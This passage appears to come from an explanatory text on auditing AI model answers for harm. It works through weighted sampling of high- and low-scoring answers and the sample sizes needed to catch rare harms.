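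The company therefore has to include some low-scoring answers and give each one more weight, as with rarely reported harms. Suppose that experts read 2,000 answers from each group. They would find about 16 harmful answers among the high-scoring ones. Each of these stands for 5 answers, so the estimate for that group would be about 80, which is roughly correct. Each low-scoring answer would stand for 495. There is a 96% chance that the experts would find no harmful answers among the 2,000 low-scoring ones, and the estimate for that group would then be zero instead of 20. If they found one, the estimate would be 495.

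Choosing answers by topic would help find harms that the company can anticipate. If 2% of the million answers were about medicines, and all 100 harmful answers were among them, then 1 in 200 answers about medicines would be harmful. Pharmacists would need to read about 600 of these for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, regardless of the answers' scores or the patients' opinions of them. For a harm that nobody has anticipated and the scorer rates as safe, the company would still need to read about 148,000 low-scoring answers for the same chance.
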